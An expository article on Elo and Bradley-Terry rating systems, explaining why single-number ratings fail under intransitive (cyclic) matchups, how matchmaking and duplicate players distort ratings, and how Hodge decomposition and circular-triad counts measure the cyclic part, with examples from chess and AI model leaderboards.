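# Intransitive rating systems for games and AI model leaderboards

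## How Elo and Bradley-Terry turn match results into one number

A rating system for a game uses the results of two-player matches to estimate how strong each player is. The best known is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed for the United States Chess Federation. The federation adopted it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) followed in 1970. Elo gives each player one number and predicts how a match will go from the difference between the two players' numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed separately, also gives each player one number and makes the same kind of prediction.

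One number per player works well when a player's strength is about the same against every opponent, but badly when the outcome depends on the particular pairing, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one rival and loses to the other. Intransitive rating systems give each player more numbers to represent such matchups. Whether the extra numbers are worth having depends on the assumptions of one-number systems, which go well beyond better players tending to win.

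Most people meet these ratings in chess, but *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) also lists Go, sports, video games, large language models and AI agents among their uses. Many rating systems for online games are variants of Elo. Glicko adds a measure of how uncertain each rating is, and Microsoft's TrueSkill, built for the Xbox, uses a slightly different probability curve. When Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, opened a Game Arena in which AI models play chess against each other, it promised a leaderboard with Elo-like rankings, according to Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is the public code behind the leaderboards of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and its introductory example fits a Bradley-Terry model.

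### The Bradley-Terry formula

The model gives each player i a positive strength π_i and sets

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The formula works like a raffle in which i holds three tickets, j holds one, and i has a three in four chance of winning. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and researchers have since used it to study journal citations, wine tastings and animal behaviour.

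The formula is easier to handle on a different scale. If i wins with probability p, the odds of a win are p/(1−p), and under Bradley-Terry they equal π_i/π_j. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds, and if s_i stands for ln π_i, the whole model becomes

ln [p/(1−p)] = s_i − s_j.

Log-odds of zero mean an even match, and swapping the two players flips the sign. The log-odds depend only on the difference between the two players' scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players it came from.

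To fit the model to a batch of results, the usual method is maximum likelihood: find the scores under which those results would have been most probable. At the solution, each player's expected number of wins over the matches it played equals its actual number of wins. (The scores stay finite only if, however one splits the players into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. An unbeaten player's score runs off to infinity.)

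Once the schedule is fixed, the Bradley-Terry fit depends only on how many matches each player won, not on which opponents they beat. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves every player's win total unchanged, so the fitted scores stay the same. Hamilton and colleagues, crediting Bühlmann and Huber (1963), list this property as one way to derive the model, since assuming that win totals contain all the information about strength leads to Bradley-Terry.

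### Elo points and the Elo update

Elo ratings put the same scores on a scale that chess players find convenient. In the version that most computer implementations use, a player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. Since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, one unit of log-odds equals 400/2.303, or about 174 Elo points. Elo uses "expected score" instead of "probability of winning" because it counts a draw as half a win. The standard Bradley-Terry model does not allow for draws, but *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data sets* (2022) lists extensions that do, the earliest from 1967.

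FIDE does not use this formula. The regulations of FIDE (2023) contain a conversion table that goes back to Elo himself, who worked from the normal curve, as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had done in a model of 1927. In the range where most games take place the choice hardly matters:

| Expected score | Log-odds | Elo points by the formula | Elo points in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
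| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 72 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 147 | 149 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 241 | 240 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 | 366 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 | 677 |

After a match, each player's rating moves in proportion to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets the largest possible change. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Take a player rated 1600 who meets one rated 1500, with K at 20 for both. The favourite's expected score is 0.64. A win brings the favourite 7.2 points, a draw costs 2.8 and a loss costs 12.8, and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

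The Elo update rule is a step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Each step measures the error of a prediction and nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces it. Here the error is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. A 90% forecast has a log loss of 0.11 if it comes true and 2.30 if it does not.

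Suppose i beats j, so that the penalty is −ln E. Raising i's score by a tiny amount raises E at the rate E(1−E), and raising E lowers the penalty at the rate 1/E. Multiply the two and the penalty falls at the rate 1−E. If i loses, the penalty is −ln(1−E), and the same calculation shows that it rises with i's score at the rate E. One expression covers both cases: the slope of the penalty is E − S. Gradient descent steps against the slope, so i's score changes by a small multiple of S − E, which is Elo's rule. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give this derivation and note that step sizes of 16 or 32 recover Elo's original updates. (They set the factor of 174 aside. On the log-odds scale, K = 32 is a step size of about 0.18.)

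Elo and Bradley-Terry share a prediction formula but compute the scores differently. A batch Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results together, while Elo updates the ratings after each match, in order. With a fixed K, an Elo rating never quite settles, because the latest few results always move it. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that if a true parameter exists, the batch estimate converges to it but the online Elo score does not. This continued movement is useful for rating a chess player who improves over the years, but it is mostly noise for an AI model that stays the same between matches.

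Tang and colleagues stress that treating Elo as online gradient descent also provides a guarantee that holds however the results were produced, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. With suitable step sizes and enough matches, the average penalty approaches that of the best fixed scores chosen in hindsight. If even those scores predict results poorly, the guarantee does not ensure good predictions.

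### Additivity

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each matchup then has log-odds of 0.847. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A beating C are s_A − s_C, which equals (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C), so they are 0.847 + 0.847, or about 1.69. That corresponds to a win rate of 84%. FIDE's table gives nearly the same result, since a 70% score corresponds to a gap of 149 points, and twice that gap, 298 points, corresponds to 85%.

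This property, called additivity, means that the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. The 84% uses no results between A and C. If the two have never met, the model can still make a sensible guess, which is a large part of its appeal. But even if they have met a thousand times, the model has no separate parameter for that pair. A pool of 100 players has 4,950 pairs, each with its own win probability, and Bradley-Terry derives all of these probabilities from 99 differences between scores.

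Additivity is the only constraint the Bradley-Terry model places on win rates, because any win-rate table that satisfies it comes from some set of Bradley-Terry scores. Each player's score can be their log-odds against one reference player, who can be anyone in the table. Additivity then ensures that the log-odds for every other pair equal the difference between their scores. Balduzzi and colleagues state that a single rating fits exactly if and only if, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero.

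The same condition can be stated without logarithms, as what Hamilton and colleagues call the product rule. If each pair plays once, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the chance that all three results are reversed. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 84% of the time, each of these cycles has a probability of about 7.6%. Cycles therefore occur about 15% of the time even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right, so a few of them in a tournament table are not evidence against it.

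### Wrong odds and wrong order

Now suppose that A and C have played often, and A wins 75% of the time instead of the 84% that the other two matchups imply, so additivity fails. If all three pairs play equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts A 115 points above B and B 115 points above C. The predicted win rates are then 66% for A against B, 66% for B against C and 79% for A against C. The true rates are 70%, 70% and 75%, so every prediction is about four percentage points off, and more data will not fix this. The order A, B, C is still correct, because each player beats everyone ranked below them more often than not.

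This can happen in a game with a lot of luck, where no one may be able to win much more than three quarters of the time. One number per player would still be enough in this small example if the curve were different. A curve that reaches 70% at some gap between scores and only 75% at twice that gap reproduces all three win rates.

Suppose instead that A beats C only 40% of the time. Then A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, which is called a majority cycle. No curve can fit these results, because each of the six possible rankings puts someone above a player who usually beats them. Any system that gives each player one number and favours the higher number will therefore get at least one of the three matchups backwards.

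Between exact additivity and a majority cycle there is a lot of room, and the literature on paired comparisons marks it off with grades of stochastic transitivity. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set them out following Fishburn (1973). Whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time:

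- weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least half the time;
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two win rates;
- strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the two.

Strong implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. Bradley-Terry sits above all of them. It satisfies the strong condition and then goes further, fixing the exact win rate where the strong condition only sets a floor. The grades come apart when the two known matchups differ, so let A beat B 80% of the time and B beat C 60% of the time:

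| A beats C | What holds |
|---|---|
| 86% | Bradley-Terry, exactly |
| 82% | Strong stochastic transitivity, but not additivity |
| 70% | Moderate, but not strong |
| 55% | Weak, but not moderate |
| 45% | None of them: a majority cycle |

A figure of 95% would also break additivity because it is too high, whereas the 75% in the earlier example was too low. Both figures satisfy the strong condition, since they exceed 70%.

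Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that matters for ranking. Okahara and colleagues show that it holds exactly when the players can be put in one coherent order, possibly with ties. It rules out majority cycles and also a borderline case in which A and B are even, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The conditions above it in the table concern only how good the predicted odds are.

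Showing that Bradley-Terry is wrong takes far fewer games than showing that a cycle exists. Suppose A is known to beat B 70% of the time, and B to beat C 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. If the true rate is 75%, a hundred games between A and C are usually enough to show that the prediction is wrong. If C instead beats A 55% of the time, the three form a cycle, but it takes several hundred games between A and C to show that C wins more than half. In a large pool, most pairs play far fewer games than that.

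## What happens to Elo ratings when matchups are cyclic

Three players, called rock, paper and scissors, form a cycle in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 70% of the time. All three start at 1500, with K set to 20. If rock beats scissors, rock rises to 1510 and scissors falls to 1490. Scissors then returns to about 1500 by beating paper, and paper does the same by beating rock, which leaves all three ratings within a point of 1500. Upsets move the ratings, but they are equally common for all three players, so gaps between the ratings don't last long as long as the three pairs play equally often.

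Equal ratings give a forecast of 50% for every match. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo has no predictive power in the pure game, in which paper always beats rock. In the 70% version, Elo's forecasts have a log loss of 0.69 per game, the same as a coin toss. Someone who knew the three win rates would get 0.61, and more games would not narrow the difference.

### Where the ratings settle

Elo ratings stop drifting when each player wins as often as the ratings predict. Suppose i and j play each other in a share q_ij of all games, i's true chance of winning is p_ij, and Elo's forecast is E_ij. The average change in i's rating per game is then

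K × Σ_j q_ij (p_ij − E_ij),

and it is zero when i's expected wins over the schedule equal i's predicted wins. Balduzzi and colleagues give the version in which every pair counts equally: each row of the true win-rate table must have the same sum as the matching row of the predicted one. A batch Bradley-Terry fit satisfies the same condition, so Elo ends up close to the best Bradley-Terry scores even when the Bradley-Terry model is false.

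When all pairs play equally often, win-rate tables with the same row sums produce the same Elo ratings. Raising A's win rate over B, B's over C and C's over A by the same amount therefore leaves the ratings unchanged. In the majority cycle from the previous section, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C only 40%. A settles 23 points above B, and B 23 points above C. Three players with no cycle, whose win rates in the same matchups are 53%, 53% and 57%, get identical ratings. A reader cannot tell from the ratings alone whether there is a cycle. In a larger pool, far more win-rate tables share the same ratings, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of players.

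Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, call a set of ratings that satisfies the condition a final rating. They prove that exactly one exists for any fixed matchmaking, provided that the schedule links all the players, directly or through chains of opponents, the ratings add up to a fixed total, and no player is certain to beat another. Their existence proof uses the fact that expected updates pull ratings back together when they are very far apart. The expected update therefore maps some large ball of possible ratings continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point in the ball unchanged. There is only one such point because the log loss, summed over the schedule, is a bowl-shaped function of the ratings with a single lowest point.

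Actual ratings keep fluctuating around the final rating. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan could not show that these fluctuations have a stable long-run distribution, but Tang and colleagues credit David Aldous (2017) with a proof that they do, without assuming that the model is true. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) shows that with a fixed K, the long-run average of a player's rating generally differs a little from the true score, but the player's predicted win rate, averaged over its schedule, is exactly right. The paper assumes Bradley-Terry, but the win-rate result holds without it, because a rating that neither climbs nor falls in the long run must gain as many points as it loses.

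K has to be reasonably small for the ratings to converge. In an example from *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018), one player beats another in three of every five games, and the system updates both ratings once per five games. With a step size equivalent to a K of about 174, each update overshoots the fixed point and leaves the ratings farther from it than before, so they never converge.

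### Who plays whom

The condition for a final rating includes the shares q_ij, so matchmaking could affect the final ratings. It has no effect if the log-odds are additive, because the true scores then predict every pair correctly and satisfy the condition on any schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove that if additivity fails anywhere, at least two schedules give the same players different final ratings, even with the same pairwise win rates.

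Their proof uses schedules in which the pairs that play form a spanning tree, a network that connects all the players and contains no loops. Such a network always has a player with only one opponent. That player's predicted wins match its true wins only if the rating gap between the two equals the log-odds of their matchup. The same reasoning applies to the network that remains when that player is removed, and repeating it shows that every scheduled pair fits exactly. The rating gap between any two players is therefore the sum of the log-odds along the only path between them. If additivity fails, there are two players connected by two possible paths with different sums. A schedule whose tree contains the first path then gives those players a different rating gap than a schedule whose tree contains the second.

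Suppose that rock and scissors never meet in the 70% rock-paper-scissors game. Scissors beats paper 70% of the time, so its Elo rating is 147 points higher than paper's. Paper beats rock 70% of the time, so its rating is 147 points higher than rock's. Scissors is therefore rated 294 points above rock, which gives it an 84% chance of beating rock under Elo, although its true chance is 30%. If rock and paper never meet instead, rock has the highest rating, and if paper and scissors never meet, paper does.

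The effect also occurs in schedules less extreme than one with a third of the pairs missing. The next table shows what happens when rock and scissors meet at various rates while the other two pairs play equally often.

| Rock–scissors games per game of each other pair | Scissors' rating minus rock's | Elo's forecast for scissors against rock (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +294 | 84% |
| 1/10 | +218 | 78% |
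| 1/2 | +70 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −56 | 42% |
| 10 | −124 | 33% |

The final ratings best fit the matchups that happen most often. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan use the term "Elotope" for the set of all final ratings that a game can produce under different schedules. The Elotope is a single point if the log-odds are additive and contains infinitely many points otherwise.

An even schedule removes this source of distortion, but the resulting order may still not be the one a user wants. Tang and colleagues prove that when all pairs play equally often, the final ratings rank players by average win rate. That order is correct under strong stochastic transitivity but may not be under weak stochastic transitivity. For example, suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is favoured against everyone, but B has the higher average win rate, and its rating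 settles about 77 points above A's. Whether this is a mistake depends on the ranking's purpose, since B does win more games in this pool.

With an uneven schedule, Elo can misorder even strongly transitive players, as Tang and colleagues also point out. It takes four players to show it. Say the true order is A, B, C, D, with these win rates:

| | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|
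| A | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| B | – | 55% | 85% |
| C | – | – | 60% |

Everyone does at least as well as the players below them against every opponent, so there are no cycles. Elo can still rate B above A, even though A would beat B more often than not, if A plays only C, B plays only D, and C and D also play each other. C settles 70 points above D, and A settles 70 above C, which puts A 141 above D after rounding. B scores 85% against D, which puts B 301 points above D and therefore 160 above A. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, likewise prove that Elo fails to recover the transitive component, roughly the ranked part, of some very simple transitive games.

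### Copies of a player

Even in a full round-robin, Elo ratings depend on who enters. If a second scissors player, identical to the first, joins the 70% game and all four play each other equally often, rock usually beats two of its three opponents and paper usually loses to two of its three. Rock's average win rate rises to 57%, paper's falls to 43%, and each scissors player stays at 50%. Rock's rating settles 35 points above those of the scissors players and 70 above paper's. Elo then predicts that rock will beat paper 60% of the time, although paper still beats rock 70% of the time.

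The 70 points also appear in the table of rock–scissors meetings, for the same reason. Adding a second copy of scissors doubles the number of games that involve scissors, so rock and paper meet half as often as the other pairs. With ten copies, rock is rated 218 points above paper, and the gap approaches 294 as more copies are added. If the log-odds were additive, adding copies would not change the other players' final ratings.

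Balduzzi and colleagues raise the problem because AI developers use ratings while training game-playing agents. In population-based training, for instance, developers train many agents side by side, copy the successful ones and drop the others, and they may use Elo to decide which agents are successful. An agent can then gain rating points without improving, because the population has filled up with versions of an opponent it beats. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose an alternative, Nash averaging, in which adding copies of an agent does not change the ratings.

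### When matchmaking follows the ratings

So far the schedule has been fixed. In practice, ratings often help determine who plays whom, since players prefer close games, so the ratings and the schedule affect each other. Online chess sites, for example, pair people with similar ratings. Tang and colleagues find that in real data the matchmaking also changes over time.

Suppose that in the 70% rock-paper-scissors example, players more than 200 points apart never meet. If all three start level, every pair plays, and the ratings stay about level. If scissors starts 294 points above rock with paper halfway between them, rock and scissors never meet, and the expected win rates in the remaining games match the rating gaps. With a small K, either set of ratings can last indefinitely, as can the two similar rankings with rock or paper at the top. The same players with the same win rates can therefore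 end up with four different sets of ratings, depending on their starting ratings.

Jabin and Junca (2014), in *A continuous model for ratings*, study this feedback in a very large pool where each player has a single true strength, so there are no cycles. If any two players have some chance of meeting, the ratings converge exponentially fast to the true strengths. If only players with close ratings meet, the ratings still converge, but the pool may split into groups that no longer play each other. Ratings within a group are then correct relative to one another, but the offset between groups depends on the players' starting ratings. Jabin and Junca consider this failure easy to spot because it leaves a gap in the distribution of ratings. In the rock-paper-scissors ladder, neighbours are 147 points apart and play regularly, so there is no such gap and the pool looks well connected.

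In a smaller pool, ratings-based matchmaking can stop Elo ratings from converging even when every player has one true strength and nobody becomes isolated. *Keeping Elo alive* (Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis, 2025) simulated online learning systems in which students are matched against exercises and both have Elo ratings. The simulation gave 1,000 students and 200 exercises fixed true values, generated answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, and had each student answer 1,000 exercises. The ratings settled close to the true values when the system picked exercises at random, and also when it picked them by rating but kept the exercises' ratings fixed. When the system picked by rating and updated both sides, the ratings kept spreading apart. The effect was stronger with a larger K, and strongest when the system aimed for even matches.

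The ratings spread too far apart because the system selects on their errors as well as on real strength. For a strong student, it is more likely to pick most exercises when they are overrated than when they are underrated. An overrated exercise is easier than its rating suggests, so the student gains too many points. Hard exercises, meanwhile, tend to meet students who are overrated at that moment, and gain too many points from them. At the bottom of the scale, weak students and easy exercises lose too many points for the opposite reason, and the errors compound. When Bolsinova and colleagues let the system choose exercises by their true difficulty, the spreading stopped. Since nobody knows the true values in practice, they propose keeping two parallel sets of ratings, so that the choice of exercise no longer depends on a rating's current error. *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* reports the same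 inflation in real data and in a simulation, where the variance of the ratings passed its true value after about a fifth of the games and kept growing.

*Mean-Field Analysis and Optimal Control of a Dynamic Rating and Matchmaking System* (Nozawa, 2025) models a pool of players whose skills drift over time and follow a normal distribution. Each game gives a noisy measurement of the difference between two players' skills. Before each round, the platform rescales all the ratings, setting their spread according to how closely they correlate with true skill. With this rescaling, the accuracy of the ratings after the next round does not depend on how strictly the platform pairs similar players. This addresses the worry about runaway spread, at least in an idealised pool where skill is a single number, but it does not help with cyclic matchups. Rescaling multiplies all the gaps between ratings by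 the same factor, so in the ladder above, scissors would stay ahead of rock at any scale.

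## Splitting match results into a ranked part and a cyclic part

Elo and Bradley-Terry keep only the part of a log-odds table that differences between scores can reproduce. The combinatorial Hodge decomposition separates that part from the rest, so one can measure what a single rating leaves out and see which matchups it comes from. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, credits Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye with introducing the method to statistical ranking in 2011. Balduzzi and colleagues later applied it to the log-odds of matches between game-playing agents.

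### Row averages and remainders

Xing's example has three items. A has log-odds of 1 against B and 1 against C, and B has log-odds of 5 against C. In win rates, A beats each of the others 73% of the time, and B beats C 99.3% of the time. The decomposition starts by averaging each player's row, counting a zero for the player against itself:

| | against A | against B | against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
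| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 5 | 4/3 |
| C | −1 | −5 | 0 | −2 |

The row averages are the scores. Differences between them give the transitive component, and subtracting those differences from the original log-odds leaves the cyclic component:

| Matchup | Log-odds | Transitive component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |

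The cyclic part is 5/3 on each step from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. These add up to 5, the sum of the three log-odds around the triangle. If the log-odds were additive, that sum would be zero.

For n players with log-odds table L, the method uses four operations, whose names come from the calculus of flows:

- The gradient turns scores into a table of differences: grad(r)_ij = r_i − r_j.
- The divergence turns a table into row averages: div(L)_i = (1/n) Σ_j L_ij.
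- The curl adds up the log-odds around a triangle: curl(L)_ijk = L_ij + L_jk + L_ki.
- The rotation averages the curl over every third player: rot(L)_ij = (1/n) Σ_k curl(L)_ijk.

The decomposition is then

L = grad(div(L)) + rot(L).

We can check this by averaging L_ij + L_jk + L_ki over all k. The first term stays L_ij, the second becomes j's row average, and the third becomes minus i's row average. So rot(L)_ij is the remainder, L_ij minus the difference between the two players' scores. If the table came from Elo ratings, the row averages are those ratings, centred on zero, and the remainder is zero.

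The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. This is because every row of the cyclic part sums to zero, so a player's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others. In the sum of products, each player's score multiplies every entry in that player's cyclic row, so it contributes the score times the row sum, which is zero.

The squared sizes of the two components therefore add up to the squared size of the original log-odds, as in Pythagoras' theorem. In the example, the squared log-odds total 27, of which 18⅔ belongs to the transitive component and 8⅓ to the cyclic component, so the cyclic share is about 31%. No other set of scores would leave a smaller squared remainder.

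According to Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, with m players the transitive component has m − 1 free parameters and the cyclic component has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. For 100 players, that is 99 for the transitive component and 4,851 for the cyclic one, which is why models such as multidimensional Elo and disc ratings are designed to compress the cyclic component into a few numbers per player.

### Cyclic components without majority cycles

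In Xing's example, A beats both B and C, so there is no majority cycle. Yet B has the highest row average, 4/3 compared with A's 2/3, because its lopsided winning record against C outweighs its losing record against A.

Xing uses the example to show how a reward model, which learns from people's choices between AI answers, can get the order wrong even when the majority picks the better answer in every pair. The true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log-odds of each choice equal the true difference multiplied by the attention people give it, and the difference between B and C gets ten times as much attention as the one between A and C.

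Whether a Bradley-Terry fit makes this mistake depends on how lopsided the matchups are. Xing proves that when all matchups are close to even, a maximum-likelihood fit nearly agrees with the averaged log-odds. The two disagree when the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C, and 5 for B over C. With an even schedule, the fit ranks by average win rate, which puts A first with 73% to B's 63%. Multiplying all three log-odds by 0.4 lowers both of A's win rates to 60% and B's win rate over C to 88%. B's average is then 64%, and Bradley-Terry rates B about 21 Elo points above A. The order switches at a factor of about 0.63. Raising B's win rate over C from 88% to 99.3% adds three units of log-odds but only 11 percentage points, so it affects B's averaged log-odds much more than its average win rate.

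With three players, the cyclic share does put some limits on what the win rates can look like. A majority cycle is impossible if the share is below one third and certain if it is above two thirds, but in between it could go either way:

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Cyclic share | Majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 55% | 50% | No |
| 90% | 55% | 45% | 46% | Yes |

Even these limits disappear in larger pools. Suppose 30 players have a strict order, and the better player wins every matchup 60% of the time, however far apart the two are in the order. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) call this kind of pool a Condorcet random tournament in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*. This pool has no majority cycles and satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but its cyclic share is 31%. Under Bradley-Terry, the best player should win more often against the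 worst player than against the runner-up, but here both rates are 60%. The log-odds are therefore not additive, and the decomposition counts the discrepancy as cyclic.

The cyclic share is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how much the cyclic component matters for prediction. Xing shows that for near-even matchups, using the best single scores increases log loss per match by about one eighth of the average squared cyclic entry. In the 70% rock-paper-scissors game, this rule gives an increase of 0.090, and the true increase is 0.082. If each choice beat the next only 51% of the time, the cyclic share would still be 100%, but log loss would increase by only 0.0002 per match, which hardly any user of the ratings would notice.

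### Unequal schedules and unplayed pairs

Plain row averages require a result for every pair and give every pair equal weight. When match counts differ, the usual remedy is weighted least squares. Choose the scores s that minimise

Σ w_ij (L_ij − (s_i − s_j))²

over the pairs that have played, where w_ij is the pair's share of all matches. At the minimum, each player's score is a weighted average over its opponents of the opponent's score plus the player's log-odds against that opponent. The remainders cancel for each player once one multiplies them by the weights, so the squared sizes still add up if one weights them too.

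The schedule then affects how the remainder is divided among the matchups. Suppose A and B, in Xing's example, meet four times as often as each of the other pairs. The cyclic component drops from 5/3 to 5/9 for A against B and rises to 20/9 in the other two matchups. A's score is now 4/9 higher than B's. The sum around the triangle does not depend on the scores, so it is still 5, but the cyclic share rises from 31% to 37%. Cyclic shares from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the weights are similar.

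Pairs that have never met should be left out of the sum, because entering a zero would treat them as evenly matched. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A has never played C, a zero creates a circulation of 1.69 where the data contain none. But leaving pairs out also makes it harder to detect a real cycle. The number of independent loops is the number of pairs played, minus the number of players, plus one. In the ladder where rock and scissors never meet, there are no loops, so single scores fit the observed matchups perfectly even though the game is cyclic.

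Longer loops also matter when some pairs have never played. When everyone has played everyone, checking triangles is enough, because any longer loop breaks up into them. For example, the circulation around A, B, C and D is the circulation around A, B and C plus that around A, C and D, since the matchup between A and C is counted once in each direction and cancels. If A has never met C and B has never met D, there are no triangles to check, but the log-odds can still circulate around the square. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, describe this as a third, "harmonic" component, orthogonal to the other two. Giving each player a single score cannot reproduce it either, so Xing counts it as cyclic.

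When one player has won every match against another, the observed log-odds are infinite. Xing adds half a win to each side, so a 10–0 record gives log-odds of 3.04.

### How much circulation comes from noise

Observed win rates differ from the true ones by chance, and these errors rarely cancel around a triangle of players. A finite set of matches will therefore almost always have a cyclic component, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

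Noise alone can put a large share of the results in the cyclic component. If equally strong players all play each other equally often, every difference in the table is noise, spread evenly across the table's degrees of freedom. On average, a fraction (n − 2)/n of it falls in the cyclic component, which is 33% for three players and 93% for thirty. More matches shrink both components but don't change this share. Real differences in strength lower the share by enlarging the transitive component, and more matches then lower it further.

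Noise can also hide a real failure of additivity. In the earlier example, where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C only 75%, the true circulation around the triangle is 0.60. The standard error of log-odds estimated from n matches with win probability p is roughly 1/√(np(1−p)). With 100 matches per pair, the standard error of the circulation is 0.39, so the estimate could easily be close to zero. An 80% chance of detecting the circulation at the 5% significance level requires about 330 matches per pair.

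A raw cyclic share therefore needs a baseline, and simulation supplies one:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the real results.
2. For each pair, simulate as many matches as the pair really played, using the fitted win rates.
3. Compute the cyclic share of the simulated results, with the same weights and corrections as for the real ones.
4. Repeat many times, and see how often the simulated share is at least as large as the real one.

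If simulations based on a single set of scores almost never produce a cyclic share as large as the real one, noise is a poor explanation of the data. Xing ran 2,000 such simulations for votes on Chatbot Arena, where the real cyclic share was 4.2% and the simulated shares averaged 2.5%. A cyclic share of 4% can therefore be good evidence against single scores, even though a share of 90% among thirty well-matched players may be no evidence at all.

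The simulation assumes that win rates stay fixed. Suppose a player improves halfway through a season and faces some opponents only before improving and others only after. The pooled results can then have a cyclic part even though one number per player was enough to describe the win rates at any moment. The test rules out one fixed set of scores, but finding out why such scores fail takes other evidence.

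### Circular triads

An older measure does not depend on the size of the odds. In 1940 Kendall and Smith reduced each pair to a winner and a loser and counted circular triads, which are sets of three players where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There is at least one circular triad among the players in any longer cycle, so if the count is zero, the results fit a single order.

Each player's number of wins is enough to compute the number of circular triads. A triad that isn't circular has exactly one player who beats both of the others. If player i beats w_i opponents, i is that player in w_i(w_i − 1)/2 triads. Summing this over all players gives the number of non-circular triads, and the rest are circular. The largest possible number of circular triads is (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number of players and (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number, so 30 players can have at most 1,120 circular triads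 out of 4,060. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is one minus the number of circular triads divided by this maximum.

Circular triads and the cyclic share can give opposite impressions. If the player who wins more often counts as the winner of each pair, Xing's example has no circular triads and a perfect coefficient of 1, despite its cyclic share of 31%. The rock-paper-scissors game with 51% win rates gets the worst possible coefficient, 0, although each match is almost a coin toss. The number of circular triads is better for judging whether an order exists, and the cyclic component for judging how far off the predicted odds will be.

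When each pair plays few matches, upsets also dominate the count of cyclic triads. In the Condorcet pool, where the better player wins 60% of the time, a single round-robin produces a cycle in 24% of triads on average, compared with 25% if every match were a coin flip. The coefficient for a large pool of this kind is about 0.04, even though the players have a strict order.

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya provide confidence intervals for the coefficient, treating the players as a random sample from a larger population. The random variation in the number of circular triads grows with the number of players, n, at a rate that depends on the pool: n^2.5 if some players tend to be in more circular triads than others, n² if all tend to be in equally many, or only n^1.5 in the special case where every match is a coin flip. Their procedure tests which case applies, then builds the interval for that case.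 The interval still describes the coefficient for noisy single results, so a low value does not establish that the underlying matchups are cyclic.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan also propose a statistic for intransitivity, which they base on the table of true log-odds and check on simulated data.

### A Bayesian version of the decomposition

Okahara and colleagues build the decomposition into the rating model instead of applying it to noisy win rates afterwards. In their Bayesian intransitive Bradley-Terry model, published in January 2026, the log-odds of i over j are

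L_ij = s_i − s_j + Σ_k Φ_ijk,

where Φ_ijk is a cyclic term for the triangle formed by i, j and a third player k. Different sets of these terms can produce the same table, so constraints cut them down to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 free coefficients. Each coefficient gets a "horseshoe" prior, a starting distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. It pulls a coefficient almost to zero if the data give it little support and mostly leaves it alone if the support is strong. If all the coefficients shrink to zero, what remains is Bradley-Terry.

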